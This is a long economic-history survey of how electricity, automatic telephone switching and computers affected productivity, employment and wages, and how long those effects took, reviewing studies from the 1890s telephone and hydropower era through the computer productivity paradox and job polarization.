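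This argument attributes much of electricity's delay to the adoption lag rather than the impact lag, which seems partly right. David and Wright had already given expensive power as one reason for slow adoption, so the disagreement is mostly about how much it mattered. But access alone doesn't easily explain the 1920s. If expensive power had been the main thing holding other counties back, they should have caught up with counties near hydropower as purchased power spread. Yet the advantage of counties near hydropower shrank only slightly between 1920 and 1930, even though national manufacturing productivity was surging. Something that helped factories in both kinds of county, such as new plant layouts or the assembly line, probably caused much of that surge.

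The local results are also relative estimates, so they can't be added up to a national effect. In the invented example, suppose electricity had raised growth by another 5 points in both industries near hydropower. The gap between them would still be 15 points and the estimate would still be 10, so the method would leave out a gain that both industries shared. It would also leave out the benefit to customers in distant cities who could buy cheaper paper or flour.

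Comparing counties can also overstate electricity's effect on national employment. If a paper mill near a waterfall took orders from a mill 300 km away, employment would rise in one county and fall in the other. The comparison would count both changes as effects of electricity, even if total employment stayed the same. The estimates are therefore good evidence that electricity changed factories within a decade or two of reaching them, but weak evidence of how many jobs it created or destroyed nationally.

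### The telephone operators

Electric motors changed many factory jobs a little, but automatic telephone switching, another electrical technology, almost eliminated one occupation, and the dates when it did so are known. In a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With the automatic system, callers turned a dial that sent electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved switches at the exchange to complete the circuit.

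Inventors had a working automatic telephone switching system in the early 1890s, but AT&T judged that human operators were cheaper and performed better. It began adopting automatic switching only in 1919, when its network had grown so large that manual switching was becoming very expensive. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, though the changeover itself took a few minutes. About 32 percent of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last exchanges changed over in 1978.

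For *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and about 26,000 pages of local newspapers to find when cities switched to dial telephone service. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Larger cities usually switched earlier, so they compare cities of similar size. The remaining differences in timing were partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until 1939.

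Nearly all operators were white, American-born women, most of them young, and Feigenbaum and Gross concentrate on this group. When a city switched, the number of these women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operator jobs had made up about 2 percent of this group's employment, but turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so 10 to 15 percent of the women in some birth cohorts might otherwise have been operators at some point.

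Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have jobs as before. The share of them working changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, compared with a loss of 0.66 points from operator jobs alone. No loss is the best estimate, but it is uncertain because the margin of error is wide. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10 percent significance level.

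Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8 points. Women in their early twenties more often moved into office jobs with similar pay, and teenagers into lower-paid service work. A measure of the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 1 percent for the whole group and 2 percent for those aged 16 to 20.

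Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers who would otherwise have gone to the telephone company, which would be a case of reinstatement. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had struggled to hire a stenographer might now find one. They rule out several other explanations, including cheaper telephone service and higher productivity. Telephone service did not get cheaper, and the change saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, too little to have created enough new jobs.

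Reinstatement did not happen everywhere, though. Employment fell after the switch in the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, and manufacturing cities, where most industrial jobs went to men, also adjusted less well. A healthy local economy with other employers of young women seems to have mattered a lot.

There is much less evidence on wages. The census first recorded wages in 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross can only compare cities at one point in time. They find no sign that young women's pay fell, but they can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. They could easily have missed a 5 percent cut, which would have mattered a great deal to the women affected.

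Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next by matching census records to family trees on a genealogy website, which let them follow women whose names changed when they married. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighborhoods and with operators in cities that had not switched.

At the next census, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. They were about 4 points less likely to be working at all, or about 7 points if they had been over 25. Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. Because a city could switch at any point between two censuses, these outcomes were measured anywhere from a few months to ten years after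 the switch.

The technology seriously hurt experienced operators but had only a modest effect on young women as a group. New workers could choose another occupation, while the operators' skills lost their value because only one employer had wanted them.

### Women, farmers and immigrants

Vidart estimates in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that electrification explains a quarter of the rise in American women's labor force participation between 1880 and 1940. In this account, electricity created more openings for skilled women, and younger women got the education to fill them. Because the effect worked through schooling, it would have taken a generation to show up in full.

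The figure comes from a model, so it depends more on assumptions than a direct comparison would. It also fits poorly with the finding by Fiszbein and colleagues that the share of manufacturing workers who were women did not change significantly. They suggest that the growth may have come in services. A separate paper, Vidart's *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility* (2024), connects early electrification to higher wages for women between 1900 and 1940, which meant that women gave up more pay if they left work to have children.

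Electricity also moved people out of farming. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) uses each county's natural potential for hydropower to estimate the effects of higher-voltage lines. Between 1910 and 1940, electrification raised the share of workers who were operatives, such as machine operators, by 3.5 percentage points in the average county, and lowered the share who were farmers by 2.9 points. These are changes in the mix of occupations, and a county's total employment could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

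The switch to separate motors may also have changed whom employers were willing to hire. In factories with shafts and belts, gangs of laborers carried materials around the floor, and employers often grouped them by language. Workers at fixed workstations needed to talk less. Benetti finds that after a county got electricity, immigrants made up a larger share of its manufacturing workers than they otherwise would have. The gains were concentrated among people from Southern and Eastern Europe. People from different countries also became more evenly spread across occupations within each industry.

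This gain was relative, since the average immigrant share across manufacturing industries and counties fell from about 19 percent in 1900 to under 5 percent in 1940, mostly because of war and immigration quotas. Like the shift from craftsmen to production workers, Benetti's result suggests that electrified factories needed less skill and experience from new recruits. It does not show whether those recruits earned more.

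### How long the local effects took

Most of these studies use censuses taken every ten years, so they usually can't distinguish a delay of one year from a delay of nine. The table gives the time from the technology's arrival in a place to the effect.

| Study | Local arrival | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiszbein and colleagues | Cheap hydropower, from the 1890s | Higher output per worker | Under 10 years on their reading; 10 to 20 years on the sturdier estimates |
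| Fiszbein and colleagues | Cheap hydropower, from the 1890s | More capital per worker, fewer craft jobs | About 10 years |
| Feigenbaum and Gross | Automatic switching, from 1919 | Fewer young operators | Almost none |
| Feigenbaum and Gross | Automatic switching, from 1919 | New entrants find other work; former operators in worse jobs or none | Visible at the next census, within 10 years |
| *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* | Higher-voltage lines | Fewer farmers, more operatives | Measured over 30 years |
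| Vidart | Early electrification | More women in the labor force | About a generation |
| Benetti | Power station or high-voltage line | Larger immigrant share in factories | Averaged over up to 30 years |

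## Computers and productivity, 1971 to 2005

The economist Robert Solow stated the best-known puzzle about computers in a 1987 book review for the *New York Times*, *We'd better watch out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Between 1948 and 1973, output per hour in the United States grew 2.9 percent a year and total factor productivity grew 1.9 percent. After 1973 the rates fell to 1.1 percent and 0.2 percent, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998). Productivity growth also slowed in most other rich countries.

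In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David put growth in output per hour at 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, when personal computers were filling American offices. That was half a percentage point below the rate from 1972 to 1988.

Solow's remark combines two questions: why productivity growth slowed after 1973, and why heavy spending on computers didn't speed it up again. Zvi Griliches thought the slowdown was "not a computer problem", and the timing supports this, since the slowdown began only two years after the first microprocessor went on sale. Some economists argued that information technology caused the slowdown because firms spent years learning to use it. But according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), computers made up only about 5 percent of American business equipment by the late 1980s, and half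 that a decade earlier. For learning to explain the slowdown, its cost would have had to be very large compared with the cost of the machines.

### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, tried to measure how much growth anyone should have expected from computers. As in Crafts's figures for Britain, each type of capital contributes its share of national income times its growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, give updated figures for 1991 to 1995: the stock of computer hardware grew about 17 percent a year, but its income share was only 1.4 percent, so

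$$0.014 \times 17\% \approx 0.24 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

Nobody can observe the income that a computer earns, so economists assume that firms buy each kind of equipment until all kinds earn the same net return, which was about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value each year to depreciation and another 34 percent because computer prices were falling. It therefore had to bring in 68 cents a year for every dollar of its value to earn the same net return as a lathe or a truck.

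Computers could be conspicuous yet remain a small part of the capital stock because firms replaced them often. In 1997 they made up about 14 percent of business spending on durable equipment but no more than about 2 percent of physical capital. They were also less widespread than Solow's "everywhere" implies. Eight sectors held 88 percent of computer capital in 1991, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

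This method assumes that computers earn a normal return, so it can't show whether they were unusually productive or a waste of money. Oliner and Sichel therefore repeated the calculation with higher returns. The contribution rose from about 0.2 points a year to 0.3 or 0.4, still far too little to offset a 1.8-point slowdown in the growth of output per hour. Computers seem not to have reversed the slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s because there were too few of them. The cause of the slowdown remains an open question, because total factor productivity had nearly stopped growing too, and growth accounting doesn't explain why.

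### Output that statisticians missed

Another explanation was that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation, they underestimate the growth of output. In the mid-1990s a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US consumer price index overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points.

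Measurement error can explain the slowdown only if it grew, because a constant error would have lowered measured growth by the same amount before 1973 as after. Griliches suggested that it could have grown because the economy shifted toward construction, trade, finance and many other services, where output is hard to measure. These sectors rose from about 50 percent of private output in 1947–1969 to 60 percent in 1969–1990. But David calculates that this shift lowered measured growth in output per hour by only 0.13 percentage points a year, less than 12 percent of the slowdown.

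David thought the growing number of new products was a better candidate. Official price indexes usually take in a new product only after it has won a substantial share of its market, so they miss its steepest price cuts. The number of running-shoe styles on sale in the United States went from 5 in the early 1970s to 285 in the late 1990s. If the average supermarket stocked half of the new grocery products, their share of its stock would have risen from about 9 percent to 46 percent between 1975 and 1992. Triplett was skeptical because the number of new supermarket products had grown faster, in percentage terms, before the slowdown than during it. David replied that the relevant figure was the rate at which new products replaced old ones. Neither estimated how much this error lowered measured national productivity growth. It could be part of the answer, but no one had shown that it was a large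 part.

Computers may have made the problem worse, because price indexes miss many of their benefits. One wholesaler that put its inventory on a computer system raised its total factor productivity by more than 9 percent a quarter. Its total inventory hardly fell, because it used the savings to carry more products, so an economist who looked only at inventory would have concluded that the system had failed.

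### Gains inside firms

Another possibility was that the gains did not exist. Many expensive computer systems failed, and faster machines often did not speed up the typing of letters. Two studies of 60 business units in the early 1980s found no sign that computers raised output. The economist Frank Lichtenberg noted in the early 1990s that two industry-level studies had found a negative effect on productivity.

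David argued that firms needed time to reorganize around computers, as factory owners had needed time to reorganize around electric motors. National data can't distinguish this explanation from the claim that computers were useless, but data on individual firms can, because some firms bought many more computers than others.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. A market research company had interviewed managers at about 25,000 sites and put a market value on each piece of hardware. Brynjolfsson and Hitt matched these values to the firms' accounts and estimated an equation of this form:

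$$\Delta \log A_i = \beta\, \Delta \log C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta \log A_i$ is the growth in firm $i$'s total factor productivity, after allowing for its workers and capital other than computers. $C_i$ is the value of its computers, adjusted for quality, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Computers cost these firms about 1 percent of their value added. If $\beta$ is 0.01, 10 percent more computers bring 0.1 percent more output, just enough to cover their cost. A higher $\beta$ means firms got more from computers than the computers themselves cost.

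The important step was to estimate $\beta$ separately from changes over one year, two years, and so on up to seven. The return was about normal over one year and up to five times as large over five to seven years.

An April 2000 draft of the paper, based on about 600 firms, gives the estimates in more detail. The simple estimates come from the equation above. The adjusted ones use only the changes in computer spending that can be predicted from other factors, such as energy prices or how modern the firm's existing equipment was. Standard errors are in parentheses.

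| Years over which the change is measured | Simple estimate of β | Adjusted estimate of β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 (0.004) | 0.020 (0.007) |
| 2 | 0.014 (0.005) | 0.028 (0.009) |
| 3 | 0.001 (0.007) | 0.034 (0.012) |
| 4 | 0.023 (0.007) | 0.023 (0.013) |
| 5 | 0.024 (0.008) | 0.019 (0.015) |
| 6 | 0.024 (0.010) | 0.023 (0.018) |
| 7 | 0.028 (0.015) | 0.036 (0.022) |

The draft's evidence that computers raised productivity is much better than its evidence on how long that took. If the surveys miscounted some computers, the errors would distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes, so the simple estimates would rise with the number of years even if the gain were immediate. The adjustment meant to correct for this removes most of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and Hitt still see an upward trend in the adjusted estimates, but the five-year figure is no higher than the one-year figure,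 and the seven-year figure is very uncertain.

A different method in the draft, which leaves labor out of the equation, gives more support to a delay of five to seven years, with $\beta$ rising steadily from 0.009 over one year to 0.044 over seven. After the same adjustment, however, most of the increase comes in the first three years. A delay of about three years therefore seems better supported. The study covers only eight years, so it could not have detected gains that took longer.

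Returns this far above normal are strange, because firms should have kept buying computers until the extra profit was gone. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think firms were also paying for things missing from the data. Uncounted hardware and computer staff explain part of the excess. They calculate that software and other technology could explain the rest only if firms had spent another $6.50 on them, unrecorded, for every recorded dollar of computers, which they consider implausible. They conclude that the missing input was mostly reorganization: new procedures, training and changes in who decided what. They infer this from the unexplained returns, since they did not measure reorganization in these firms over time.

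Some of the gain may also have been taken from other firms, since a retailer with better computers can draw customers away from a rival. But when competing firms all improve their service, much of the benefit goes to customers and doesn't appear in any firm's sales figures. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

### Computers and the organization of work

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied reorganization directly in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. Firms that used more information technology also tended to employ more skilled workers, give front-line workers broader jobs, let them make more decisions and rely more on self-managing teams. Each of these changes was more productive when combined with the others, and computers had a larger effect on the demand for skilled labor in firms that had also reorganized.

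Firms that combined computers with decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt. Firms that bought computers without changing how people worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none. This would explain why early studies disagreed so much, since the average effect across both kinds of firm could easily be close to zero.

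Factory owners had a similar problem when they attached electric motors to the old shafts and belts. The parallel is reasonable, but with computers too, well-run firms were probably quicker to make the changes and might have done better anyway. The evidence that computers and reorganization went together is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain.

Either way, some large firms were getting good returns from computers by the early 1990s, several years before national productivity growth picked up.

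### The revival of 1995 to 2004

From 1995 to 2004, output per hour in the United States grew by nearly 3 percent a year, almost double the average of the previous two decades. Oliner and Sichel, who in 1994 had explained why computers mattered so little, now found that information technology was most of the story. Comparing 1991–1995 with 1996–1999, they estimated that growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 percent a year to 2.7 percent. (The first figure is higher than David's for 1988–1996. The years differ, and the government revised the national accounts in October 1999.)

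They had not changed their minds about the method. Business investment in computers more than quadrupled in real terms in four years, and the same arithmetic that had given a small contribution now gave a large one. The speed-up of about 1 percentage point came from several sources:

- Firms' use of more computers, software and communication equipment per hour of work added almost half a point.
- Faster productivity growth in making computers, and the chips inside them, added about a quarter of a point.
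- Other kinds of capital added less than 0.05 points.
- Faster growth of total factor productivity in the rest of the economy accounted for the remainder, roughly a third of a point.

When a chip maker learns to put more transistors on a chip, its productivity rises at once, and no customer has to reorganize anything. The part of the productivity revival that came from making computers is therefore weak evidence of how long a technology takes to benefit the firms that adopt it.

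Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued that the revival had come entirely from making computers. Gordon estimated that output per hour at computer manufacturers had grown 25.1 percent a year from 1972 to 1995, when they made up 0.9 percent of business output, and 35.1 percent a year afterward, when they made up 1.5 percent. Their contribution to national growth therefore increased by

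$$0.015 \times 35.1 - 0.009 \times 25.1 \approx 0.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

This accounted for the whole speed-up in Gordon's first estimate of the trend, which excluded the effect of the economic boom. With revised data, Gordon's estimate of the speed-up rose to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for everything else. So the disagreement with Oliner and Sichel was mainly about how much of the growth elsewhere was temporary. Output per hour kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and for some years after, which counts against the view that this growth was mostly a by-product of the boom.

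Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, concluded that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s because installing them disrupted work. In his model, these costs would shrink once the investment boom ended, and computers would then add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the disruption. Computers also need a lot of support after installation, so much of the cost that Kiley treated as temporary was permanent.

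If David was right about reorganization, its gains should appear mostly in total factor productivity, the last item on Oliner and Sichel's list, which includes anything firms get beyond a normal return. The gain in that item is real, but it is a residual, and Oliner and Sichel don't show that reorganization caused it. The larger gain from using computers is what one would expect when firms buy much more equipment because its price has collapsed.

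### The slowdown after 2004

Information technology contributed less to American growth after the dot-com crash of 2000, and from about 2005 output per hour grew at roughly half the rate of the previous decade. Syverson finds that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year, and that correcting for unmeasured intangible capital makes the American slowdown larger.

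In 2008 the economists Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh projected that private-sector productivity would grow about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade, only moderately below its average since 1995. They had good reason to take information technology seriously, since early studies had dismissed it and been proved wrong. But the fast growth of the previous decade did not continue, and productivity grew more slowly than they had projected.

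### How long computers took

The delay to 1995 was 24 years from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, 18 from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and 14 from the IBM PC in 1981. Large firms had been using mainframe computers since the 1950s, and counting from then gives more than forty years, about the same as the usual figure for electricity. The microprocessor is probably the fairest starting point for a comparison, because it made computing cheap enough for ordinary business use, much as Niagara's large-scale power did for electricity in 1895. That gives about 25 years in both cases, but the match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the choice of dates.

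Most of this delay was the time computers took to become a significant part of the capital stock. The delay was probably only a few years for firms that had bought them, so faster diffusion could have shortened the national delay considerably.

The short life of the revival makes the comparison with electricity harder. Fast productivity growth in American factories also lasted about a decade, and a technology that raises the level of productivity as it spreads should produce a temporary surge. Nine years of growth at nearly 3 percent instead of about 1.5 left output per hour roughly 12 percent higher than the old trend would have. But after the 1920s, other sectors took over from manufacturing and productivity in the whole economy grew at least as fast in the following decade, whereas nothing took over from computers after 2004.

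Another possibility is that the revival came from newer developments rather than as a delayed payoff from the computers of the 1970s and 1980s. It began just as chip prices started to fall faster and businesses started to connect their computers to the internet. If these changes caused most of it, the lag was very short, and the 24 years between the microprocessor and the revival measure how long it took to invent something better rather than how long firms took to adapt.

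## Computers, wages and office jobs, 1980 to 2010

*How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger 1991) reports that American college graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. Many economists argued that computers widened the gap by raising the productivity of educated workers more than that of others, an effect they called skill-biased technological change. National productivity growth did not recover until 1995, so if they were right, computers changed relative pay more than ten years before they visibly changed output per hour.

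### Computers and pencils

Krueger used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. In October 1984 and October 1989 it asked people whether they used a computer at work, and the share who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. Krueger estimated an equation of this form:

$$\ln W_i = X_i \beta + \alpha C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $W_i$ is worker $i$'s hourly wage, $C_i$ is 1 if the worker uses a computer and 0 otherwise, $X_i$ is a list of other characteristics, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. In 1989 computer users earned 38 percent more than non-users. The gap was 21 percent after controlling for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar characteristics, about 14 percent after adding detailed occupation, and 11 percent after also adding industry.

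Graduates were much more likely than other workers to use computers, and the gap was widening. Krueger calculated that the spread of computers could therefore account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education in the 1980s.

The wage premium for computer use rose slightly between 1984 and 1989, as computers spread to more ordinary workers. Krueger argued that it should have fallen if it existed because employers gave computers first to people they already paid well.

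DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested this with three German surveys from 1979 to 1992, each covering almost 30,000 workers. The surveys listed the tools that people used in their jobs, so DiNardo and Pischke could run the same kind of regression on other tools:

| Tool or working condition | Pay difference after allowing for education, experience and so on |
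|---|---|
| Computer | 11 to 17% |
| Telephone | 12 to 14% |
| Pen, pencil or other writing material | 11 to 13% |
| Calculator | 9 to 13% |
| Sitting down | about 10% |
| Hand tools such as hammers | about −10% |

The 12 percent pay premium for using pencils presumably arises because office jobs pay more than manual ones, and people in office jobs use pencils, telephones and chairs. When DiNardo and Pischke put all the office tools into one regression, the computer premium was still 7 to 13 percent, among the largest for any of the tools. The pencil result therefore shows that Krueger's method would find a computer premium even if computers had no effect on pay, but it doesn't show that they had none.

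Data that follow the same workers over time are more informative. In French data, computer users earned 7 percent more than similar non-users, but workers who started using a computer gained less than 1 percent. A British study that followed the same workers found that about two thirds of the premium remained, though its author had to assume that nobody in the sample used a computer in 1981. In the German survey of 1979, about a tenth of workers knew how to use a computer but didn't use one in their job, and they still earned about 14 percent more than similar workers, which also suggests that the premium partly reflects differences between people.

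DiNardo and Pischke also note that if the whole premium Krueger found reflected higher productivity, computers should have added 0.38 percent a year to American output in the mid-1980s, while Oliner and Sichel's growth accounting gave only about 0.16 percent.

Computers probably did not cause most of the wage premium that Krueger measured among computer users. But a technology can also change the pay of people who never use it. Telephone operators in the 1920s lost their jobs to switches they did not operate, and a comparison of users with non-users would have missed that effect.

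### Routine tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane shifted the question from who uses computers to what computers do. Because computers follow explicit instructions, they could take over tasks that people did by following rules, such as copying records, adding up columns or sorting payments. They were much less able to negotiate, diagnose an unusual fault or clean a cluttered room, because nobody could write down the rules for these tasks.

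As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and need fewer people for routine tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. They also need more people for work that computers make more valuable. An analyst who can get sales figures in a minute instead of a week can answer more questions, so the firm may want more analysts.

Later researchers sorted occupations by these tasks. Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, use four groups:

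| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Secretaries, bank tellers, data entry keyers, retail salespeople | Managers, physicians, programmers |
| Physical work | Machine operators, assemblers, dressmakers | Janitors, bartenders, home care aides |

Routine jobs tend to be in the middle of the pay scale, with managers and professionals at the top and janitors and care workers near the bottom. The task account therefore predicts a decline in middle-wage jobs rather than a steady advantage for more educated workers, and this is roughly what happened. Routine occupations fell from about 56 percent of American employment in 1982 to 42 percent in 2017, while the shares of both non-routine groups grew. Firms also moved routine work abroad in these years, so computers don't account for the whole decline.

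### The timing of the rise in inequality

If computers caused the rise in inequality, inequality should have risen most in the 1990s, when firms were buying the most computers. In 1984 fewer than 10 percent of American workplaces had a personal computer. The typical city had about one PC for every six workers in 1990 and one for every two in 2000.

*Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute working paper, dates most of the growth in inequality after 1979 to the early 1980s and concludes that computers cannot have been the main cause. Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, point out that wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s even though computers kept improving. They say the theory of skill-biased technological change also fails to explain changes in the pay gaps between men and women and between black and white workers.

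Computers may have affected work before the PC. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997), in *Computing Inequality*, estimate that computers may explain 30 to 50 percent of the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970. But computers were still a tiny part of American business equipment in the late 1970s, so they seem unlikely to have caused a sudden change in pay a few years later.

A better response is that relative pay depends on the supply of graduates as well as on the demand for them. In the standard model,

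$$\text{growth of the college premium} = \frac{\text{growth of relative demand} - \text{growth of relative supply}}{e}$$

where $e$ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. Suppose $e$ is 1.5 and technology raises the relative demand for graduates by 3.5 percent a year for two decades. If their relative supply grows by 5 percent a year in the first decade, the premium falls by 1 percent a year. If supply growth then slows to 2 percent, the premium rises by 1 percent a year, even though technology has not accelerated at all.

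Goldin and Katz (2012) and other defenders of the technology explanation argue that machinery had been raising the demand for skill in America for most of the 20th century, and that the premium jumped after 1980 largely because the supply of graduates was growing more slowly. This answers the objection about timing, but it also implies that computers only continued an old trend. The supply of graduates can't explain everything about the 1980s, because shrinking unions and a federal minimum wage that was losing value to inflation also widened pay gaps.

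### Cities with many graduates

National data contain only one history of pay and computers, so many explanations can fit it. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010), in *Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution?*, compared 217 American metropolitan areas instead. In their model, firms can choose between an old way of working and a new one based on PCs:

$$Y_{\text{old}} = K^{1-\alpha}\left[aS^{\rho} + (1-a)U^{\rho}\right]^{\alpha/\rho}$$

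$$Y_{\text{new}} = PC^{1-\alpha}\left[bS^{\rho} + (1-b)U^{\rho}\right]^{\alpha/\rho}, \quad b > a$$

Here $S$ is the number of skilled workers, $U$ the number of unskilled workers, and $K$ ordinary capital such as machinery. Because $b$ is larger than $a$, the new method depends more on skilled workers. Before PCs, graduates earned a relatively low premium in cities where they were plentiful. The new method was therefore cheapest in those cities, and firms there adopted it first.

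In the model, cities with few graduates keep the old method, cities with many switch completely to the PC-based method, and those in between use both. In cities that use both, extra graduates don't lower the graduate wage premium, because they let more firms switch to the PC-based method, which increases demand for graduates. The premium should therefore rise most in the cities that started with the most graduates, until it differs little between cities.

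This fits what happened between 1980 and 2000. A city with 10 percent more graduates relative to other workers in 1980 had about 1.5 more PCs per 100 workers by 2000, even when Beaudry and colleagues compared workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Its college premium also rose 0.7 percentage points more. There was no such pattern between the 1940s and 1980. In 1980 the premium was lower in cities with more graduates, but by 2000 this relationship had largely disappeared.

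Graduates might have moved to cities where firms were about to need them. To check this, Beaudry and colleagues predicted each city's 1980 education level from the share of its teenagers enrolled in school in 1880, and got similar results. Migration in anticipation of the PC is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. Well-educated cities could still have had some other lasting advantage that began to matter more after 1980, for example because finance and professional services grew.

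These results are good evidence that computers raised the relative demand for graduates. But they measure one change over twenty years, so they don't show whether the premium in educated cities rose mostly in the early 1980s or mostly in the 1990s. Because the estimates are relative, they also don't show how much of the national increase came from computers.

The graduate wage premium may have been only a temporary effect of the transition to computers. Some economists have argued that graduates are better at putting a new technology to work, so firms bid up their pay while reorganizing and stop afterwards. This would explain how pay could change before productivity. If there was such a transition, it lasted more than 25 years, because Beaudry and colleagues found that the pattern across cities was slightly stronger in 2008 than in 2000.

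Computers probably affected relative pay before national productivity growth recovered, but the effect before 1985 was probably small. The case for a long gap between the two depends on attributing early 1980s changes in relative pay to computers, which is the weakest part of the evidence.

### Routine jobs and recessions

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) shows that the share of American employment in clerical and administrative work fell gradually over the computing era. But a gradual fall in an occupation's share can hide sudden job losses, because the share also falls when other occupations grow. Jaimovich and Siu therefore measured the number of routine jobs per person aged 16 and over. It was roughly constant until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. About a fifth of that period fell during its three recessions or within six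 months of them, but 88 percent of the decline happened in those months.

| Recession | Fall in routine jobs per person |
|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | 3.5%, and a further 1.8% in the slow recovery |
| 2001 | 6.2% in the two years around the end of the recession |
| 2007–2009 | 11.3% in the two years around the end of the recession |

Routine workers already accounted for 97 percent of the fall in employment per person in the recessions of 1970 and 1975, but after later recessions their jobs stopped coming back. After the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, total employment per person began to recover within six months. After the next three, it kept falling for 17 to 23 months even though output was growing. Jaimovich and Siu trace these "jobless recoveries" to routine occupations.

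A plausible explanation is that managers put off reorganizing an office while business is good, then do it when they have to cut costs anyway. Jaimovich and Siu's data are consistent with this but don't test it. Routine jobs also include factory work, and competition from China, rather than computers, caused some of the factory job losses after 2001.

In the 1990s the number of PCs per worker roughly tripled, yet routine employment per person was almost flat from the early 1990s until the 2001 recession. An economist looking for displacement in 1999 would have found little, and the two largest falls in routine employment came later.

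### Old firms and new firms

Displacement and reinstatement can also happen in different firms. Esposito and Zhang use Census data to separate jobs at existing employers from jobs at new ones, in a paper that also simulates AI's effects. Both work at micro1, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Micro1 recruits people to help train AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work, but the historical data are public.

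From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million payroll jobs a year. Firms one to five years old lost 0.44 million a year on net, and older firms lost 0.52 million. Firms founded in 1978 or later had 45.7 million jobs in 1998, or 42 percent of the total. Employment at firms founded before 1978 fell from 67.7 million in 1978 to 62.0 million in 1998.

These figures alone are weak evidence about the effects of computers. A new firm can only add jobs in its first year, and the number of firms in a fixed group of old firms can only fall. A similar pattern would probably appear in any growing economy, and the data don't go back far enough to compare the computing era with an earlier one.

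Esposito and Zhang's comparison of industries is more relevant. They estimated how exposed each of 84 industries was to automation from its mix of occupations in 1980 and the 1980s automation patents related to those occupations. They compared industries within the same broad sector. The table shows the difference in employment for an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, as a percentage of its 1978 employment. Standard errors are in parentheses.

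| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms founded in 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |
| All firms | −4.13 (2.13) | −3.46 (9.77) |

Established firms in exposed industries had clearly fallen behind by 1982. Newer firms seem to have made up some of the ground by 1998, but the standard error is larger than the estimate, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

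Even the precise result is hard to attribute to computers. The shortfall opened up between 1979 and 1982, when the country had two recessions and the IBM PC had only just gone on sale. Most of the patents used to measure exposure came later. When Esposito and Zhang ranked industries by how much routine mental work they involved, which is closer to what office computers replaced, they found no clear pattern in either group of firms. When the comparison was not limited to industries in the same sector, newer firms also did much worse in exposed industries, by 17.6 points in 1998 with a standard error of 6.0. The recovery through new firms therefore appears only in some versions of the comparison.

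### New job titles

The Census Bureau regularly revises its index of the job titles that people report. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor and three co-authors compared successive editions of the index and estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Reinstatement was therefore very large over those eight decades.

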